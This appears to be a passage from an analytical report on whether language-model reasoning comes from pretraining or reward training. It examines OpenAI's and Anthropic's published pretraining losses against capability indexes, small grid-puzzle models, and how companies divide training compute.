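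The test is harder than it looks. Computers store the letters "h" and "i" as the numbers 104 and 105, so the most obvious BF program for "hi" has 104 plus signs, a print command, one more plus sign and another print command. A model that understands the language perfectly can still lose count of the plus signs. The tasks also allow no trial runs, which most people would need in an unfamiliar language. All six models date from 2024, so the scores can't show whether current models still fail.

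The most useful comparison is between the last two columns. OpenAI had trained o1 extensively with rewards, and on two of the three BF tasks it did far better than GPT-4o. This supports the view that rewards help reasoning carry over to unfamiliar material. But o1 was first pretrained on text, which evidently didn't prevent the later rewards from producing that improvement.

Han and colleagues propose to reverse the usual order:

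1. Train a model from scratch with rewards on invented tasks, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. These would use a small set of tokens, so that random attempts sometimes succeed.
2. Gradually add tokens and harder tasks.
3. Keep the model's middle layers, where they expect the reasoning ability to be, and replace the layers that read and write tokens so that the model can learn language.

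They would also store facts in a separate memory and give the model only a little text at a time. With less text in view, they argue, the model would have fewer chance correlations to exploit and would be more likely to learn a general procedure.

As a substitute for this plan, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick which of four vectors is perpendicular to a given one. For $[-2, -1, 0]$, the answer might be $[0, 0, 2]$, because multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives zero. Before this training, the model was right on 89% of the test questions. Reward training raised this to 93%, but when the model first learned to imitate bare answers, it scored 80% after reward training.

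This experiment gives a fair reason to avoid fine-tuning on answers that leave out the working, since the model learned to reply immediately and then had no steps for the rewards to improve. But both versions started from the same pretrained model, which already solved most of the problems, so comparing them can't show what pretraining itself prevents.

Their evidence that reasoning learned on artificial tasks could transfer to language is also indirect. Developers have found it useful to train models on code before ordinary text, and children who learn programming do better on some other tasks. Code is an artificial language with strict rules, but models learn it by predicting the next token in programs that people wrote. The evidence from code therefore supports starting with structured text at least as much as it supports starting with rewards.

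They also cite a study in which a transformer with random parameters learned to do modular arithmetic and balance brackets when the researchers trained only the layers that read and write tokens. Transformers may therefore need less preparation for simple procedures than one might expect, though these tasks are much simpler than solving unfamiliar problems in language.

Han and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties. Collecting data through trial and error is slow and expensive, and skills learned on a narrow set of games may not transfer. Knowledge and reasoning may also be hard to separate. For example, if someone pours unbearably hot coffee into another cup, most people would expect that cup to be porcelain rather than metal, but it isn't clear whether they remember this or work it out.

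### Small models that solve grid puzzles

Some small models solve reasoning puzzles without training on any internet text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has 27 million parameters. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model trained on about 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by rotating the grids and swapping their colours, and reportedly solved about 40% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI.

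The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 32% on its unpublished puzzles and 2% on the harder second version. It then changed parts of the model to find out what produced the score. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well, so the hierarchical design mattered little. Having the model repeatedly revise its answer mattered much more. Most of the score also remained when the model trained only on the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on.

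Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and about 7 million parameters, and it improves a draft answer over many passes. She reported about 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, higher than many large language models scored at the time.

These models learned to revise a draft repeatedly, which is close to deliberate reasoning, without training on text. Pretraining on text is therefore plainly unnecessary for this kind of puzzle. But both models learn mainly from correct answer grids, so they are not evidence that rewards can teach reasoning. They also can solve only the kind of puzzle they trained on. A model trained on coloured grids can't read a word problem, and solving Sudoku requires a separately trained version. A single general reasoning system would have to carry a method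 from one kind of problem to another, which these models don't attempt.

### What a venture without text would have to show

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience and discover knowledge for themselves instead of learning it from people. A system that learned in invented environments and then needed far less text than usual to reason about problems stated in words would be much stronger evidence than success at another game, which would add little to what AlphaGo Zero already showed.

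Silver's earlier work suggests that the head start is hard to give up. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from rewards, using a proof checker that accepts only valid steps. Few kinds of reasoning are closer to Go than mathematics with such a checker, but DeepMind still began with a pretrained language model.

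## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers outside the leading AI companies can rarely afford to pretrain a model at full scale, and the companies usually keep their own results secret. On 22 November 2026, however, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in a post by Jakub Pachocki, and on 4 December Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to AI development based partly on this loss, while Kaplan argues that the loss alone would make a poor limit. Their figures are also evidence about where the reasoning ability of the largest models comes from.

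### What OpenAI's models could do at each loss

Pachocki argues that the loss largely describes what a model can do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of a chain of thought. Pachocki writes that this motivated OpenAI to bring out the ability deliberately, which led to its reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing what he calls groundbreaking results.

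These differences look small because the loss is a logarithm. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the true next token a probability of about 37%, compared with 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. The differences compound over a text. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 would give a typical 100-token passage about 3,000 times the probability, and the model with a loss of 0.76 would give it about ten billion times the probability.

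The order of events favours Pachocki's view. If GPT-4 could already reason in steps before OpenAI trained models specifically to do so, that training built on an existing ability. The experiments with worked examples in PaLM's prompts also support his view. But Pachocki gives no test scores for GPT-4's base model, so this part of his case depends on his judgement of what counts as productive.

He also identified his thresholds after the fact, and he says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which losses. He expects further major abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, so almost any new ability in that range would fit. Predicting a specific ability would be a much better test.

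The mathematical results can't show how much the lower loss contributed, because the model at 0.76 was also newer than its predecessors in other ways, probably including its post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accepts Pachocki's account of events but asks how much of the link between loss and ability exists only because everything about these models improves over time.

Pachocki himself names the most important gap in his measure. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

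### Company code as a test text

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this measure because the company relies on it most when judging its pretraining. He warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. If a developer adds more code to the pretraining text, loss on the company's code may fall a lot while the model gets only slightly better at following an argument in prose.

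A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the curve. GPT-4o introduced a new one, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for it. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 960 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/960, or about 0.948 per token. This increase of 0.038 is nearly half the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the model is no worse. The new tokenizer could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

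Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file would avoid this, since that number is the same however a model splits the file. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggesting such a measure for comparing companies.

Anthropic's losses are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the companies test on different text. Anthropic's figure for Claude 3 Opus is 0.295, about a third of GPT-4's, yet the two models scored almost the same on the capability index described next. Until the companies test on the same text, each one's losses are useful only for comparing its own models.

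### Combining many tests into one score

Kaplan compares the losses with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks. It has to account for some benchmarks being much harder than others, and for hardly any model having been tested on all of them.

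The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on the same scale. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, this makes it possible to score a model from any subset of the tests. In a common form of the theory, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

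$$P_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, the models at 130 and 150 should score 88% and 98%. The same 20-point difference in capability therefore produces a gap of about 46 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 10 on the easier one. Epoch sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 130 and GPT-5 a capability of 150. Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method but includes some internal tests.

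The index's formula makes every ten-point increase correspond to the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark. There is no independent reason to think that an increase from 130 to 140 reflects as large an improvement in reasoning as one from 140 to 150.

Benchmarks are easiest to build for tasks where a program can check the answers, and RLVR also works best on those tasks. In its own analysis of recent progress, Epoch AI warns that models may have improved more slowly at tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, the index exaggerates how much reward training has improved reasoning in general.

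### Large gains at almost the same loss

Kaplan's comparison appears in two Chinese press accounts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and the IT之家 report mentioned at the start. The table uses 机器之心's figures, which are slightly more exact, with Epoch's own scores beside them as a check. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
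|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The two indexes never differ by more than about two points, so the capability scores don't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. The losses have no similar outside check.

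GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Claude Sonnet's score rose 10.5 points across three versions in eight months with no visible change in loss, and most of that gain came with version 3.7, which can write a long chain of thought before it answers. Something other than better pretraining must have produced most of these gains, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. It was probably not the only cause, since companies also improve the examples that models imitate in post-training. The reasoning models also write far more before answering, but that alone would not have raised GPT-4o's score much, since a vote among 64 of its solutions hardly improved its results on AIME.

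The loss listed for o1 is its base model's loss before any reward training, so part of the pattern is true by definition. The equal losses therefore show that GPT-4o and o1 had very similar base models, perhaps the same one, but not whether reward training made o1 better or worse at predicting text.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after o1 and before o3. Its loss was clearly lower than theirs, yet o1 scored 5.5 points higher and o3 12 points higher. Release date can't explain o1's lead, since o1 came out first. Epoch's confidence intervals for GPT-4.5 and o1 nearly overlap, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is well outside the margin of error. On these tests, a better base model with conventional post-training therefore did worse than a slightly weaker one trained to reason.

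Users and developers also thought less of GPT-4.5 than one would expect from its loss. Epoch's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as earlier models and that OpenAI then quietly retired it.

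This reception makes it easy to overlook what the lower loss did achieve. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained neither of them to reason at length. Arranging three of the models by loss and type of training makes this clearer:

| | Conventional post-training | Trained to reason with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.904 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | ? |

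If the two gains simply added up, the missing model would score about 152.5. It would score higher if a better base model also learned more from rewards, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which would make it roughly the missing model. But GPT-5.5 also has more than a year of other improvements over o1, so we couldn't tell from its score whether the two gains simply add up.

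Some of the ten points may also come from better conventional post-training, since GPT-4.5 was nine months newer than GPT-4o. A small difference in loss is also not always meaningful. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that developers can make the loss look worse without harming the final model, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. A difference of 0.002, like the one between o1 and o3, could easily come from such choices.

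Every OpenAI model in Kaplan's comparison has a loss below GPT-4's 0.91, the level at which Pachocki says a model could make good use of a chain of thought. The Claude models' losses are on a different scale, but by Epoch's index even Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than GPT-4. The comparison therefore shows how much reward training can add once pretraining has gone that far. It gives no reason to think that the same training would have turned GPT-3.5's base model into o1. Anyone with access to that base model could test this, and a large gain from reward training would be strong evidence against Pachocki's view that the ability was present at GPT-4's loss but not at higher losses.

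### Why Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right

Reinforcement learning could have made an existing ability reliable or taught o1 new methods, and in either case GPT-4o and o1 would have equal losses and very different scores. Kaplan's figures are therefore consistent with Pachocki's claim that reinforcement learning draws out capabilities created in pretraining.

They do refute the idea that a finished model's ability can be estimated from its loss. Pachocki doesn't hold that view, since he says one weakness of his own measure is that it ignores chain-of-thought reasoning.

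Pachocki's history of OpenAI's models can't refute Kaplan's view either. Kaplan doesn't deny that models with lower losses can do more, and he values the loss as a tool for research and forecasting. Every model in that history after GPT-3.5 also had better post-training than its predecessors, so someone who thought most of the gains came from reinforcement learning would also expect ability to rise steadily.

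To settle whether pretraining gives language models a head start in deliberate reasoning, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give the base model behind a system such as o1 many attempts at each problem, as outside researchers have done with Qwen's base models. Pretraining loss and index scores can't replace this test.

Falling losses may more directly affect reasoning without written steps. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that, as the loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing a chain of thought. A better base model evidently does more of the work in the passes through its layers that produce the answer. This makes it better at solving problems, but without visible steps it doesn't count as deliberate reasoning in this report. It might still help with deliberate reasoning by making each written step more reliable.

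### The loss fell faster in 2026

Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, at the end of 2025. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch's scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2.

The loss then began to fall steeply. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By November, the loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

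Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's curve as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped improving, and the data support him. They also make it harder to treat 2023 to 2025 as typical. Progress in pretraining may only have paused during those years, when pretraining seemed finished and reinforcement learning seemed to add everything new.

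The available indexes, however, show no matching acceleration in capability, which would be expected if a lower loss means a more capable model. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break in the trend at that time. In Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, capability even rose more slowly in the period when the loss fell much more. The index rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. It rose by about 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141.

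The acceleration in capability came earlier. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that this was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, and that Anthropic adopted it later. The timing fits, but Anthropic's data are sparse, and something else, such as help from AI in writing code, could explain its acceleration.

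#### Better predictions or better use of space

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR have proposed an explanation for the mismatch. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. Getting better at using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same, and both indexes let models write as much as they need.

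Suppose that in 2025 better use of output tokens raised the index by 12 points a year and better pretraining raised it by 2. If the contributions in 2026 were 4 and 10, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, with no visible break even though the main cause had changed. On this account, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning at first, and much of it now comes from pretraining.

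The idea is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, by about the same amount. METR calls the note unfinished work that has had less review than its usual reports. One could test the idea by limiting every model to the same short answer length. If pretraining was driving scores, they should have risen faster in 2026 under that limit. OpenAI's finding that models can do more without a chain of thought as the loss falls is weak evidence for the idea.

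Another possibility is that the indexes don't measure what changed. They consist of questions with known answers, whereas Pachocki's example of what came with the lower loss is success on open problems in mathematics. A model could improve greatly at open problems while gaining little on tests where it already does well.

Pachocki also expects each further fall in the loss to matter more than the last. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some details of any text are impossible to predict. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but less than a quarter if it were 0.3. Nobody knows the true figure. If Pachocki is right, capability should have risen especially fast in 2026, so the steady trend of the indexes counts somewhat against his view, unless the indexes don't measure the relevant abilities.

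#### Is the acceleration real?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, particularly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. The size of the change is also open to disagreement because there are just 13 models. According to Techkoll, METR's estimates range from four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend.

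Anthropic's figures suggest that the acceleration is not purely an artefact, because the company tested different models on different text. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then fell about twice as fast, reaching 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had fallen more steadily before 2026.

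Outside developers can help check the test. Microsoft has run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and reports a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman says is in the same range as the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If several companies did this with models of known ability, the results would show whether a low loss on OpenAI's code reflects general ability or mostly familiarity with similar code.

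Anthropic's recent models also show that post-training still matters while the loss is falling. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 on Anthropic's index. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss, 0.243, but also a higher score, 177.4. Overall, though, scores rose as the loss fell. From Fable 5 in June to the unreleased November model, the loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by 16.4 points. Everything else about the models was also changing, so these figures can't separate the effect of better pretraining from that of better rewards.

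It is also unclear what kind of pretraining lowered the loss. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation by AI. Kaplan names synthetic data as one of the main uses of computing at AI companies. That data may include many solutions written by reward-trained models, as the training text of some open base models probably does. If so, the recent fall in loss is weak evidence about what models can learn from ordinary internet text.

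### How much computing goes into rewards

Public information on how companies divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning is incomplete. In October 2025, Transformer reported that reasoning training had for a time given gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. That helps explain why OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch estimates. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

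Post-training had become much more expensive by then, and Transformer describes its cost as approaching that of pretraining. If the two were equal, reinforcement learning would use at most about half of a model's training compute, since post-training also includes learning from examples. Epoch's researchers expected that post-training could not keep growing at that pace for much more than another year before reaching the limits of available hardware.

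*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports a statement by Scale AI's Chetan Rane that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells training data and reinforcement learning environments to AI companies. The figure is a share of one supplier's projects and can't be converted into a share of computing. Companies can collect pretraining text without Scale's help, so its business would lean towards post-training in any case.

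Anthropic has published a total but no breakdown. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and many took far less. Kaplan adds that better algorithms have contributed so much that total training computing is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He also says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use a great deal of computing. The figure for a single training run therefore leaves out much of the computing a company uses to work out how to train the model.

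None of these figures shows whether companies divide their computing in anything like the proportions that worked best in the chess experiments.

The change in cost may be more informative about reasoning than the exact share. OpenAI gained 15 points between GPT-4o and o1, when this kind of training still cost little compared with pretraining. That is what one would expect if pretraining had already done most of the preparation. The later rise in spending has two possible explanations. Companies may have used up the abilities that were easy to draw out and begun to teach the models things that pretraining hadn't prepared them for. Or they may have found that training with rewards still worked at larger scale, and spent more to get more of the same improvement.
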